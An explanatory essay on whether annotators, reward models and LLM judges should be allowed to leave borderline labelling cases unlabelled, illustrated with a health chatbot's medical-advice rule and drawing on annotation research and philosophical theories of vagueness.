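# Letting Annotators, Reward Models and Judges Leave Borderline Cases Unlabelled

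## What a borderline case is and what an annotator can do with one

Data annotation means labelling texts, images or other raw material to train or test AI systems. An annotator, who may be a crowdworker, a specialist or another AI model, applies a written rule to each item and records a verdict. Most items are clear, but a borderline case is one that the rule neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. A project can require annotators to label such items anyway or let them leave the items unlabelled. The effect of that choice depends on what the labels are for.

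### From written rule to finished label

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They describe annotation as a form of measurement. A team defines a concept explicitly, then turns the definition into instructions for annotators to apply to each item. The team checks the results, usually by measuring how often annotators agree, and then decides which label goes into the finished dataset. This last step is called adjudication. When several people have labelled the same item, the team often keeps the majority's label. Three of the ten interviewees believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but they had to give each one a single label because the next stage of the work required it.

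That next stage is often a classifier, a model that sorts new items into fixed categories. In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, Schuster (2024) describes a standard case in which each training example lists measurements of one tumour and its label, malignant or benign. The training procedure looks for the boundary that reproduces as many of the labels as possible. The examples don't record the annotator's doubts, so a label the annotator was unsure of affects the boundary as much as one they were certain of.

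Chatbot developers also collect labels by showing annotators a prompt with two responses and asking which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which a reward model learns from these comparisons to score any response, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training with human feedback, Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces each comparison to a chosen and a rejected response before fitting the reward model. The reward model is based on a 1952 formula for turning pairwise contests into scores.

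Labels also serve as the answer key in evaluations. For *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 914 descriptions of medical complaints and asked emergency physicians to judge how urgently most of the patients needed care. They then scored 12 language models by how often they matched the agreed urgency level on the clear cases. If a label in the key is arbitrary, a sensible answer to that item counts as an error.

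### Why an item is hard

Annotators hesitate for different reasons, and a team that misreads the reason applies the wrong remedy. Harvey and colleagues cite annotation managers who blamed annotators for every item with low agreement and refused to pay large numbers of workers, when unclear instructions or inadequate data were the more likely cause.

Of the reasons a case can be borderline, vague wording is the closest to what philosophers mean by the term. A vague word has one meaning but no sharp boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "tall", which picks out a single property although no particular height makes a person tall. "Offensive" works the same way in a content policy. *CoPE* (2025), a paper about a small content-labelling model, deals with this by replacing a ban on offensive content about protected groups with a ban on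 calls for violence, with violence defined and the groups listed. That leaves annotators far less to argue about, but sharpening a rule usually changes what it covers, and this narrower rule lets through offensive material that stops short of a call for violence.

Rules can be incomplete as well as vague. Suppose an annotator has to mark names as places or organisations and meets "Berlin decided", an example from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026). "Berlin" here stands for a government, and the instructions don't cover that use. Adding one sentence to them settles the case. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) classes such gaps as flaws in task design, separate from difficulties in the text itself.

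An ambiguous item has several distinct readings. Zhang and colleagues found an example in a preference dataset, where the prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself, in prose, as a robust and scalable server. The other displayed the program's command prompt and waited for input. Each response fits one reading of the request, so an annotator who must pick the better one first has to guess what the user wanted. The researchers attributed about a fifth of the disagreements they categorised to underspecified prompts of this kind.

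The meaning of "ambiguity" varies between papers. Harvey and colleagues use it for instructions that do not determine the label, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues use it for both multiple meanings and blurry edges. Grouping the two is reasonable because they often occur in one word. For example, "harmful" may mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a team that settles on emotional harm still faces a blurry edge.

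Sometimes an annotator lacks the information needed to label an item. Whether a post containing a slur is hate speech can depend on whether its author belongs to the group the slur targets and has reclaimed the word, and the annotator may see only the post. Harvey and colleagues call this impossibility, because rewriting the instructions will not help; the team has to supply more context or drop the item. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gave annotators a separate option for a simple version of this problem. Five people judged whether uses of "rather than" in research papers annoyed them. They could answer "unsure" if they could not decide and "garbled" if text extraction had left the sentence unreadable. A single option for both would have mixed doubts about the writing with text extraction errors.

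Two responses can also be equally good. Lambert shows his audience two short poems by different chatbots about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. A reader who knows everything relevant about both poems may confidently judge that neither is better.

The remaining reason is that the annotator may lack the knowledge to decide. A lay person cannot tell from a table of tumour measurements whether the tumour is malignant, though a pathologist might see it at once. The remedy is a different annotator. However, an "unsure" button catches only the gaps in knowledge that annotators notice, and they do not always notice them. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) lists lack of expertise among the reasons why annotators may be highly confident and still label wrongly.

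In all of these cases at least one person could in principle hesitate, but annotators can also disagree when each of them is sure. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one chatbot wrote 356 words and another 53, and annotators were divided over which response they preferred. Zhang and colleagues found that some annotators strongly favoured one response while others strongly favoured the other in 11% of pairs in one preference dataset and 15% in another. In the second dataset they inferred strength from the gap between two separate helpfulness scores, so "strongly" there is their interpretation.

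A similar pattern appears at the border between hate speech and merely offensive speech. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words behind their labels. Among pairs of annotators who labelled a post differently, 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping, sometimes identical, words. These pairs seem to have weighed the same evidence against different thresholds. The highlights do not show how sure anyone felt, and some disagreement is just noise. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that annotators contradict their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

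*Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates the uncertainty that an individual annotator can report from the disagreement that appears only when several annotators' judgements are compared. An option to abstain can record one annotator's hesitation, but it will not reveal that two confident annotators disagree. Finding that disagreement requires more than one label per item.

### The possible answers

Under **forced choice**, every item must receive one of the substantive labels. Lambert describes the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, which runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with no midpoint, so even an indifferent annotator has to favour one response. Lambert compares it with a five-point scale that has a midpoint for a **tie**, the verdict that neither response is better.

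**Abstention** is a labeller's permitted choice to give no verdict. It differs from a tie, which is a verdict the labeller reaches by comparing the responses. If an interface offers only one of these options, labellers will use it for both kinds of answer.

An **unassigned case** is an item that still has no verdict when labelling ends. Many abstentions are resolved before then. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven student volunteers checked the category labels of 400,000 scanned documents and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". The project lead reviewed every "unsure" and gave the document a verdict where possible. The team reported the remaining documents separately, counting them as neither correct nor errors. Medical projects use a similar process. For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered each question about a patient's record,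 and a senior haematologist took over whenever either or both abstained or their answers conflicted.

Annotators can also give a **response set**, which is all the labels they consider reasonable for an item. For example, the physicians who rated cases for AcuityBench could choose one of four levels of urgency or mark two neighbouring levels as both defensible. A **soft label** is a probability or proportion in place of a single category. If seven of ten annotators say yes, the soft label is 0.7. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends keeping such distributions because they represent ambiguity explicitly. However, the number alone does not show where the ambiguity came from. It is 0.7 if seven annotators are certain the answer is yes and three are certain it is no, and also if all ten report being 70% sure of yes.

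Much of the literature on language models uses "abstention" to mean a model declining to answer a user, rather than an annotator leaving a case unlabelled. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models hold back on questions that have no answer. Its annotators read 300 model responses and labelled each as a full abstention, a partial one or none. These labels can be firm, because an annotator can be certain that a model declined. A model used as a labeller, such as an LLM judge (a language model that grades other systems' outputs), abstains in the annotator's sense when it returns no verdict, which leaves a gap in the data.

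### One thousand replies about medicines

Suppose a company wants to find out how often its health chatbot breaks the rule against giving individual medical advice. An annotator marks each reply in a sample of 1,000 as "advice" or "not advice". One user takes tablets for high blood pressure and asks about ibuprofen for a headache. "Take 400 mg now" is clearly advice. "Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory painkiller" and the refusal "I can't advise you on medicines" clearly are not. But the chatbot might reply, "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so people on your tablets often choose paracetamol." This describes a group, but the user has just said that they belong to it, so the word "individual" in the rule does not settle which label is right.

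Of the 1,000 replies, 300 are clearly advice, 600 clearly are not, and 100 are borderline, like the paracetamol reply. The table gives one possible result for an annotator under forced choice and for one who abstains on exactly the borderline replies. The 60–40 split of the borderline replies is invented, and the same annotator might well divide them differently next month.

| | 300 clear advice | 600 clear non-advice | 100 borderline | Finished data |
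|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 300 advice | 600 not advice | 60 advice, 40 not advice | 360 advice, 640 not advice |
| Abstention allowed | 300 advice | 600 not advice | 100 abstentions | 300 advice, 600 not advice, 100 unassigned |

The forced annotator's sheet gives a single figure, 36%, for the share of replies that give advice, but readers can't tell the 60 doubtful entries from the 300 clear ones. The abstaining annotator's sheet supports only a range, from 30% if none of the borderline replies count as advice to 40% if all of them do, and it shows which 100 replies the company needs to look at again.

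Two measures describe the difference. **Coverage** is the share of items that receive a verdict, here 100% and 90%. **Selective accuracy** is accuracy on those items. In the notation of *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), with C correct verdicts and E errors among N items, coverage is (C + E)/N, and selective accuracy is C/(C + E), which is one minus the paper's "selective risk". If a labeller abstains on everything, coverage is zero and selective accuracy is undefined, because its denominator is zero.

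If both annotators mislabel 18 of the 900 clear replies, the abstaining one scores 882/900, or 98%, at 90% coverage. To score the forced one, the company also needs a key for the 100 borderline replies, and philosophers dispute whether those have correct labels. Suppose it uses a second forced annotator, who also calls 60 of the 100 advice but picks them independently. The two will match on about 52 of the 100 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), so the first forced annotator's accuracy comes out near 934/1,000, or 93.4%, despite being as careful as the abstaining annotator on the clear replies. Real annotators share some leanings and would match more often, which would narrow the gap.

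Selective accuracy can also be misleading. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) objects that accuracy on answered questions alone doesn't show how much coverage was given up to achieve it. An annotator who labelled only the 200 easiest replies could score close to 100% while leaving the other 800 unlabelled.

Real annotators abstain less neatly than the one in the table. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) uses data in which ten people sorted 2,999 consumer complaints by product and could decline to label any of them. They gave a label 97.2% of the time on the tenth of complaints that were easiest for a classifier, and 82.7% of the time on the hardest tenth. Complaints that are hard for a classifier are only a rough stand-in for cases that a rule leaves open. But if those rates carried over to the medical replies, the annotator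 would abstain on about 17 of the 100 borderline replies and about 25 of the 900 clear ones, so most of the blanks would fall on replies that the rule settles. The ten people also varied in how often they abstained, from about 3% of complaints to about a quarter.

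## Whether a borderline case has a correct label

Scoring the forced annotator on the 100 borderline replies about medicines assumed that each reply has a correct label. Philosophers who work on vagueness dispute that assumption, and much of their work responds to an ancient puzzle called the sorites paradox. Schiffer (2015), in *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness*, illustrates it with the word "girl". A human female is a girl at nine and not at forty. By ordinary logic, it follows that at some age she is a girl and one second later she is not. The premises are plainly true, but the conclusion is hard to believe.

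Schiffer thinks that none of the many theories of vagueness comes close to general acceptance, so a labelling team has no standard theory to adopt. It can still work out what its annotators' verdicts would mean under each theory. The test case here is the paracetamol reply, which told a user what people on the same tablets often choose.

### Soames: the rules leave a gap

Scott Soames (2003) holds in *Higher-Order Vagueness for Partially Defined Predicates* that the rules for a vague word do not settle every case. A predicate is an expression, such as "blue" or "is advice", that applies to some things and not to others. The rules for a vague predicate give sufficient conditions for applying it and sufficient conditions for denying it. Nothing meets both sets, but some things meet neither, and the predicate is undefined for them. The things it applies to form its extension, and the things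 it does not apply to form its anti-extension.

His main example is "blue", which people learn from samples rather than a definition. A child hears everyone call an object of one shade blue and an object of another shade not blue, and comes to accept a pair of rules, one for each shade. The child learns more pairs from more samples, and eventually counts as understanding the word. A pair belongs to the language only if the overwhelming majority of speakers follow it whatever the context. Speakers do not agree that widely about every shade between blue and green, so the rules do not cover some of those shades.

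Soames, in *The Possibility of Partial Definition*, invents a word whose definition leaves some cases undecided. Islanders without a common language agree to call certain blue objects "bluege", and agree that certain green and other objects are not bluege. They make no rule for some in-between shades, which do not occur on the island. Suppose an object has such a shade, with four barely distinguishable shades between it and the nearest bluege one, and four between it and the nearest one that is not bluege. The islanders could decide to extend the word to it, but the case for saying that the word already applies is exactly as good as the case for saying that it does not. Someone who knew every fact about the object and the agreement would be no better able to say which is right.

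Soames therefore rejects both "it is bluege" and "it is not bluege". Matthew McGrath, commenting on a similar example in an earlier book by Soames, thought it more natural to withhold judgement on both. In *Reply to Anil Gupta, Matthew McGrath, Jamie Tappenden and Timothy Williamson*, Soames (2002) answers that the two attitudes are equivalent once the speaker also recognises that no further facts could settle the matter. Two abstentions recorded the same way can differ in whether further facts could settle them. An annotator who does not know whether ibuprofen raises blood pressure can look it up, but one who knows all the pharmacology and still cannot say whether the paracetamol reply is "individual" advice has found a gap in Soames's sense.

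Neither abstention means "no". On Soames's account, the rules may not make the reply advice, yet it can still be a mistake to accept that the reply is not advice. A team that stores blanks as negatives therefore misrepresents what its annotators meant.

Speakers may fill the gap during a conversation. Soames imagines a row of patches running from clearly blue to clearly not blue, in which neighbouring patches look the same side by side. Suppose (the numbers are illustrative) that "blue" is undefined for patch 40, a speaker calls it blue, and the others go along. "Blue" now applies to patch 40, every bluer patch, and patch 41, which looks the same as patch 40. This puts a sharp line between 41 and 42. But a speaker who looks at those two and calls 41 blue adopts a standard that covers 42 as well. Any attempt to point at the line moves it, and Soames thinks this is why there seems to be no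 line.

Soames also uses these shifting standards to answer the sorites paradox. A speaker led along the row calls patch after patch blue, stops at some point, and on the way back may decline to call some patches blue that they called blue before. Soames sees no contradiction, since each verdict can be true by the standard in force when the speaker gave it. The absurd conclusion would follow only if a single standard made every step true, and none does. The speaker's freedom has limits, however. Someone with normal sight who calls a clearly blue object "not blue" says something false and gives evidence of not understanding the word.

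On this account, a verdict on the paracetamol reply is a decision that also settles other cases. If the annotator marks it "advice" and the team goes along, then a more pointed reply ("With your tablets, paracetamol is the better choice") is advice too, and so is any reply that nobody could distinguish from the original by how personal it is. If the same annotator marks such replies "not advice" a month later, the standard has changed, but neither label was a mistake. People can handle such changes in conversation, but they damage a dataset that pools both months under one label, because nothing in the file shows which standard the annotator was using.

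### Shapiro: competent speakers may go either way

*Rejecting Excluded Middle* (Soames, 2017) lists Stewart Shapiro among the developers of the same kind of view. Shapiro emphasises that a competent speaker may go either way on a borderline case. Two annotators who understand the rule and have read the paracetamol reply carefully can label it differently without either doing anything wrong. An agreement statistic would still count the pair as a failure.

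Shapiro and Soames both hold that the extension of a vague word shifts as speakers move along a series. Jason Stanley has objected to this, and MacFarlane endorses the objection in *Vagueness as Indecision*. Someone walking past a row of patches might call the first one red and then say of each later one that it is red too. "Too" is appropriate only if the speaker ascribes the same property each time. If "red" expressed a slightly different property at each step, "too" should sound wrong, but it doesn't.

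Soames's account allows a reply. He holds that each shift is the smallest possible and that speakers mistake it for no shift at all, so they would say "too" without noticing anything wrong. But then ordinary speakers are regularly mistaken about whether they are still saying the same thing, which is a real problem for a theory of how they use words.

### Wright: borderline cases do not produce silence

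In *Vagueness, Response Dependence and Rule-Following*, Crispin Wright argues that a gap in the rules is the wrong model for ordinary vague words. His example is "dommal", a word invented by Timothy Williamson. By definition, every dog is a dommal and no non-mammal is. There is no further rule, so the definition does not cover cats, which are mammals but not dogs. Someone who understands the definition will say they are in no position to judge whether a cat is a dommal, and someone who insists on yes or no has misunderstood it.

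People faced with a borderline bald man instead form weak opinions, which conflict from person to person and change from one occasion to the next. Competent speakers tolerate these opinions if they are expressed tentatively enough. Wright argues that if "bald" had a gap like the one in "dommal", competent speakers would all decline to give a verdict, but the borderline region is one of "expectable and admissible divergence".

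The consumer complaints weakly support his description, since the people who sorted them could decline any item but still labelled most of the hardest ones.

The objection is strongest against an account on which a word's meaning merely leaves some cases undecided. On Soames's view, the meaning of "blue" also permits speakers to extend the word, which the definition of "dommal" does not. He can therefore expect speakers to give verdicts on borderline cases, to differ, and to tolerate each other's verdicts. Part of the objection survives, though. Wright distinguishes failing to reach a view from judging that no view is available, and he thinks borderline cases produce the first, if they produce silence at all. Soames (2017) reports that people often shrug and say things like "call it what you like", which sounds more like a judgement that nothing settles the matter. Neither philosopher offers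 data on which response is more common, but a labelling team could find out by asking annotators why they abstained.

Wright also describes the Forced March, which resembles forced-choice annotation. A questioner leads someone case by case from the clearly bald to the clearly not bald and demands a verdict each time. Someone who never changes the verdict ends by saying something false. Someone who changes it or stops answering does so between two cases without being able to point to a relevant difference. If competent use of a word always meant following its rules, nobody would be competent. Wright avoids this conclusion by denying that competence with words like "bald" consists in following rules in that sense.

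He explains the idea by comparing the use of "red" with castling in chess. A player checks the stated conditions, such as that the squares between king and rook are empty and that neither piece has moved, and may castle if they hold. For "red", nobody can state such a condition except that the thing is red. One way to develop this is to say that competent people's judgements in good conditions help to fix what counts as red, so that when those judgements become inconsistent, there is no further fact about what the word requires.

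Wright accepts that people can misapply "red", and so that some norm must govern the word, but he thinks the norm is too thin to support a question about what it requires in borderline cases. He admits that he has no general proof that vague words work like this, and for any that don't, the original question still arises. Labelling rules may be exceptions, because a content policy states conditions, much as the castling rule does. However, those conditions often contain words like "individual" that behave more like "red".

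### A gap left on purpose

In *Vagueness as Indeterminacy*, Weatherson discusses "child*", a word Mark Sainsbury invented. It applies to everyone under sixteen and to no one aged eighteen or over, so sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds are its borderline cases. Many philosophers deny that "child*" is vague, because the borderline range has sharp edges, starting on a person's sixteenth birthday and ending on their eighteenth.

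Brian Weatherson would count "child*" as vague, since he takes vagueness to be indeterminacy in what a word denotes, whatever its boundaries are like. He rejects the argument that "child*" cannot be vague because nobody can build a sorites paradox from it. "Has few children", said of academics, is vague, and nobody can build a convincing sorites paradox from it either. An academic with one child has few and an academic with five does not, but no one feels compelled to agree that if one child is few then two are, and if two are then three are. He allows that if "child*" has no definition for the ages in between, it is precise on his own account too.

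For labelling, the classification matters less than the difference in how annotators should behave. An annotator who knows the definition and knows that someone is seventeen has only one right response, which is to give no verdict. Both "child*" and "not child*" are errors, and an adjudicator can mark them as errors. With "blue" there is no such check, because competent people will not agree on which shades fall in the gap. (That lack of a clear border around the borderline cases themselves is called higher-order vagueness.)

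The company could write a rule with a deliberate gap for its chatbot:

- A reply is advice if it tells the user to take or avoid a medicine.
- A reply is not advice if it contains no such instruction and does not mention the user's health.

"Take 400 mg now" meets the condition for advice. "Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory painkiller" meets the condition for non-advice, and so does the refusal "I can't advise you on medicines". The paracetamol reply meets neither condition, because it gives no instruction but mentions the user's tablets. Annotators who abstain on it are following the rule correctly, and the company can test whether they do. But the wording of the conditions can still be vague in the ordinary way. For example, it is debatable whether "You might want to avoid ibuprofen" is an instruction.

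A gap like this can be sensible. MacFarlane cites Jamie Tappenden's observation that legislators and judges sometimes avoid drawing a line early, so that later decisions can be made with a better understanding of the situation. Similarly, a company that has never seen its chatbot's replies may prefer to collect the unclear ones before it rules on them. It then has to tell annotators in the instructions that the gap is deliberate, because those who think it is an oversight will try to fill it.

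### Williamson: a border that nobody can find

Epistemicists, of whom Williamson is the best known, accept the conclusion of the sorites argument. They hold that there is an exact second at which a human female stops being a girl, and that every borderline statement is either true or false. Vagueness, on this view, is a kind of ignorance that no investigation can remove. The paracetamol reply either is or is not advice, and a forced annotator who marks it makes a guess that is right or wrong. A correct answer key to the 100 borderline replies exists, but nobody could compile it. When the company compares two forced annotators, it learns how often their guesses match but not how often either is right.

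Wright illustrates the idea with height. Suppose people use the phrase "more than six feet tall" but may judge only by eye. They would be sure about some people, unsure about others, and inclined to change their minds about a few, much as speakers do with "bald", but the phrase would still have an exact border. Wright then objects that this border could be lost. Imagine that priests who know what six feet is teach others to use the phrase by eye, without explaining it, and then die out. The survivors' usage is no longer tied to exactly six feet, because none of them has any grasp of that standard. For "bald", the epistemicist cannot point even to a forgotten definition. Wright grants that Williamson may have explained why nobody can know where the border lies, but says that epistemicists have never explained why nobody can know the principle that determines where it lies.

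Williamson's best defence of epistemicism, as MacFarlane presents it, is that every plausible rival has hidden borders too. A theory with gaps still needs a border between the last apple to which "large" applies and the first for which it is undefined, and nobody can say where that is either. If all the theories share the difficulty, it is no reason to prefer the ones that also give up classical logic. This puts epistemicism on a level with its rivals, but does not explain how everyday usage could fix a border to the second.

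Williamson pressed this point against Soames. Soames says speakers don't notice a sharp line between "true" and "undefined" because it moves whenever they look for it. Williamson asked whether it wouldn't be simpler to explain a single line between "true" and "false" the same way, and drop the gap between them.

In his 2002 reply, Soames imagines a speaker who sees a distant car and says "It looks green", when the car is well inside the range that everyone would call green. On Soames's view, the phrase expresses its default property in the language, which covers the clear cases, excludes the clear non-cases and leaves the rest undefined. On the view Williamson suggests, the phrase has to express one of a great many properties with exact borders, and nothing about the conversation picks out which one. The same problem arises when speakers agree to call an intermediate object green. Their agreement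 settles that anything greener is also green, but not which objects are now *not* green, and a theory without gaps has to classify every remaining object as one or the other.

That is a good argument for having a gap, given that vague words shift with context, but it does not remove the line at the gap's edge. According to Soames, the clear cases of "looks green" are the things that every speaker who understands the phrase and has normal eyesight would judge to look green. But it is hard to say who counts as understanding the phrase without assuming which things are green. In 2002 he called this the most serious unsolved problem for his theory.

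In 2017 Soames proposed starting from small groups whose members communicate easily, rather than from all English speakers. An experimenter takes each person along a row of patches from the red end until they first answer "not red", then back from the other end until they first answer "red". The experimenter repeats this over many rounds and records every "I can't say". For that person, "red" is true of the patches they call red in every round, false of those they call not red in every round, and undefined for the rest. People can share what Soames calls a micro-language only if none of them always calls something red that another always calls not red. On this test, an item is undefined for a person who wavers on it, even if they never answer "I can't say".

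Under the proposal, someone could in principle find the edge of the gap, whereas no one could ever find the epistemicist's border. But the proposal also splits English into many slightly different languages. The edge also depends on the length of the test, since an extra round can remove items from the clear ranges but never add any.

### Supervaluationism: true on every way of drawing the line

Supervaluationists try to keep classical logic without accepting a hidden border between true and false. Their central notion is a precisification, a way of making a language completely precise. A precisification is admissible if it leaves the clear cases unchanged and respects connections of meaning, and it may divide the remaining cases arbitrarily. In Schiffer's summary, a statement is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

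Suppose the rule against individual medical advice can be made precise in two admissible ways. On the first reading, a reply is individual only if it tells this user what to do. On the second, it is enough to say what people in the user's position do. "Take 400 mg now" is advice on both readings, so "this reply is advice" is true of it. The paracetamol reply is advice only on the second, so the same statement is neither true nor false of it. Yet "this reply is advice or it is not advice" is true of the paracetamol reply, because it holds on both readings.

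Soames objects that an "or" statement cannot correctly be called true unless at least one of its halves can. He adds that the method looks circular, since we must already understand what it is for a statement to be true on one precisification before we can find out whether it is true on all of them. This earlier notion of truth would have to be hidden beneath the ordinary one, which Soames finds implausible.

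A supervaluationist can answer that accepting the oddity makes it easier to explain other statements, which Soames has to explain less directly. Take a borderline bald man, Joe, and the statement "If Joe is bald, he would be bald with one hair fewer". It seems plainly true, and it is true on every admissible precisification. On Soames's account both halves are undefined, and so is the whole statement under the logic he prefers. Williamson used examples like this against him. Soames replied that speakers use the sentence to convey a different statement that is true, that any standard which counts a man as bald would still count him as bald with one hair fewer. The reply works, but it needs a second statement to explain what the supervaluationist's truth conditions explain directly.

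The example is useful for labelling. Two replies may both be borderline, with one more personal than the other in every way that matters. There is no answer key for whether either is advice. But an annotator who marks the less personal one "advice" and the more personal one "not advice" has made a mistake, because wherever the team draws the line, the more personal reply is advice if the less personal one is. An automatic check could catch this. A forced label on a borderline item may be impossible to score by itself and still be wrong in combination with another.

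### MacFarlane: a verdict is a plan

John MacFarlane begins with a new worker at an apple-sorting plant. The supervisor points at apples on the belt and calls them large, medium or small. The belt has a millimetre grid, so the worker can already see how big each apple is. The worker learns how to use the word "large" in this plant. MacFarlane concludes that the judgement "that is a large apple" is at least partly a plan. Someone who judges an 84 mm apple large plans to apply the word to apples of that size and bigger. They propose the plan to others by saying so aloud, and the others accept it by adopting it too.

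MacFarlane models this with completely detailed plans, which fix a cut-off for every vague word. People rarely have a plan that complete, so their state of mind is compatible with many such plans. When the worker accepts that an 84 mm apple is large, this rules out only the plans on which it is not large, so some of the remaining plans still count an 83 mm apple as not large. A borderline case is one on which the remaining plans differ, and giving a verdict on it is permissible. MacFarlane counts this as an advantage over supervaluationism, on which a borderline verdict is not true and so presumably impermissible.

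MacFarlane and Soames disagree about which other items a verdict covers. Soames holds that calling an item blue also makes anything that looks the same count as blue. MacFarlane holds that a verdict covers only that item and clearer cases. He argues that if it also covered an unknown range of other items, speaker and hearer could not know what they had agreed. His version is easier for a labelling team to apply. Under it, a ruling that the paracetamol reply is advice would not decide the status of a slightly vaguer reply, which would need its own ruling.

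The difficulty for MacFarlane is that calling an 84 mm apple large and an 83 mm apple not large seems to go against the meaning of "large". He replies that drawing such a line is usually unwise but never forbidden. A college admissions officer who fixes an exact cut-off score before reading the files loses the flexibility to respond to the applicants who turn up. But an exact line can be sensible at the apple plant, where every apple has to go in some crate.

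Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore would say that an exact line gives the word a special technical sense, as when ketchup counts as a vegetable in a school-lunch programme. MacFarlane answers that after the ketchup ruling one can add "but of course it isn't a vegetable", whereas it would be very odd to say that the 83 mm apple is medium for sorting purposes but not really medium.

That test gives a mixed result for labelling projects. A company might say that the paracetamol reply "counts as advice under our policy, though it isn't really advice", and to that extent its label has become a technical term like the school-lunch vegetable. Anyone who reuses the data then needs the company's rulings as well as its labels. The comparison with the apple plant is also imperfect because the supervisor speaks to someone who accepts her word. An annotator who labels alone proposes a plan that nobody has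 accepted, and two annotators may be following different plans without knowing it. Someone has to choose between the plans, and who should do so is a separate question.

### What a verdict and an abstention record

Schiffer doubts that this question matters to someone who has to decide. He imagines two judges with a case that the law does not determinately settle. One believes the case has no correct answer, and the other believes it has one that nobody can know. Both must rule, and must turn to the same considerations, such as which result is desirable and which rule would be sound for future cases. Kent Greenawalt disagrees, because he expects the judge who believes in a correct answer to keep studying the legal materials, and thinks this may bring her closer to what the law requires.

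Schiffer is right about a judge who already knows that the case is indeterminate, since she would be looking for an answer she believes nobody can find. Greenawalt has a point about a judge who only knows that the case is hard, and annotators are usually in that position. A puzzling item may have an answer in a part of the guidelines they have not reread.

The theories therefore make little difference to whether an annotator who must choose a label picks "advice" or "not advice". They differ over whether that verdict can be wrong, whether it commits anyone to treating other items the same way, and what a blank means. In the table, the item is the paracetamol reply, and the annotator understands the rule and has all the relevant facts. The row for a deliberate gap uses the two-part rule about instructions and the user's health.

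| Account | What a verdict on the reply is | What an abstention records |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate gap ("child*", "dommal") | An error, because the rule gives no verdict here | The correct response, which an adjudicator can check |
| Soames | A permitted decision, if others go along, which also settles clearer and indistinguishable replies | That the rules run out here and the annotator has not extended them |
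| Shapiro | A permitted decision, and the opposite one was permitted too | That the annotator left the choice open |
| Epistemicism (Williamson) | A guess, right or wrong, that nobody can check | Ignorance that no research would remove |
| Supervaluationism | An error of overclaiming, since the verdict is neither true nor false | That acceptable ways of sharpening the rule disagree |
| Wright | A permitted opinion, provided that the annotator holds it tentatively | That this annotator formed no opinion this time, not that none is available |
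| MacFarlane | A plan for using the word "advice", offered to the team | That the annotator has not yet settled on a plan for such replies |

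## Where the unassigned range begins and ends

When a team adds an "unassigned" label between "advice" and "not advice" to end arguments about where advice stops, it replaces one border with two, one between advice and unassigned and another between unassigned and not advice. There is no obvious reason to expect annotators who could not place the original border to place these two any better. This is the usual objection to any account that puts borderline cases in a third category, and it is why philosophers worry about higher-order vagueness.

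### Two borders in place of one

Teller's *Predicates Without Extensions* sets out Mark Sainsbury's argument that the word "child" classifies people without drawing boundaries. Nobody believes that a single heartbeat turns a child into a non-child. Suppose we sort people into children, non-children and borderline cases. A single heartbeat would then have to turn a child into a borderline case, which is just as hard to believe. Adding a category between "child" and "borderline" creates new boundaries, and so does every further category. If we pool all the doubtful categories, we are back to three groups, and nothing in how people use the word marks where the undoubted children stop.

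Degrees of truth do not avoid the problem. If "she is a child" can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, there is still an exact moment when its degree of truth drops below 1.

Teller reports that Wright found Sainsbury's conclusion incredible, because it allows some things to satisfy a condition although there is no set of exactly those things. Teller offers an argument that makes the conclusion less strange. Someone who nudges logs out of a neat stack eventually has a heap. An exact meaning for "heap" would have to fix which micrometre of movement made the difference, and do the same for heaps of bricks, laundry and snow. But the word got its meaning through a finite process, which can draw only finitely fine distinctions. Even the scientists who define the metre leave a tiny uncertainty in it.

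A labelling guideline is finite too, often a few conditions and some examples. It can give the unassigned range an exact edge only if its conditions mention something countable, as those for "child*" mention birthdays. Teller suggests treating a word as if it had an exact extension wherever it applies clearly enough, much as physicists treat water as a continuous fluid although it consists of molecules. That is reasonable for the 300 clear cases of advice, but it doesn't help at the edge.

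Some philosophers reply that the border of the third category is vague as well, because "definitely" is a vague word. Rayo (2005), in *Vague Representation*, objects that this reply withholds information exactly where we want it, though he doesn't call it false. If you ask whether Harry has left the party and hear that all the bald people have left, you learn the answer only if Harry isn't a borderline case of baldness. An instruction such as "abstain unless the reply is definitely advice" has the same defect. Annotators can follow it on "Take 400 mg now", where they didn't need it, but it doesn't help them with the replies they were unsure whether to call definite.

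### Soames: doubt about what the rules are

On Soames's account, a person is "determinately bald" if the rules for "bald" and the facts about their hair settle that they are bald. For each person, it seems, the rules and facts must settle that they are bald, settle that they are not, or leave the question open. If so, "determinately bald" has an exact border, and Sainsbury's objection applies.

Soames answers that it can be unclear which rules a language has. He divides a row of people, from hairless to full-haired, into five regions according to the descriptions competent speakers give them. The table sorts the medicine replies into his regions, but each placement is a guess that a team would have to check against its annotators' behaviour.

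| Region | What competent speakers do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virtually all say "advice" | "Take 400 mg now" |
| 2 | Most say "advice"; few if any confidently say "not advice"; a significant number hesitate | "With your tablets, paracetamol is the better choice" |
| 3 | Verdicts vary between people and over time, and many people are reluctant to give one | "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so people on your tablets often choose paracetamol" |
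| 4 | As in region 2, with "not advice" in place of "advice" | "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" |
| 5 | Virtually all say "not advice" | "Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory painkiller" |

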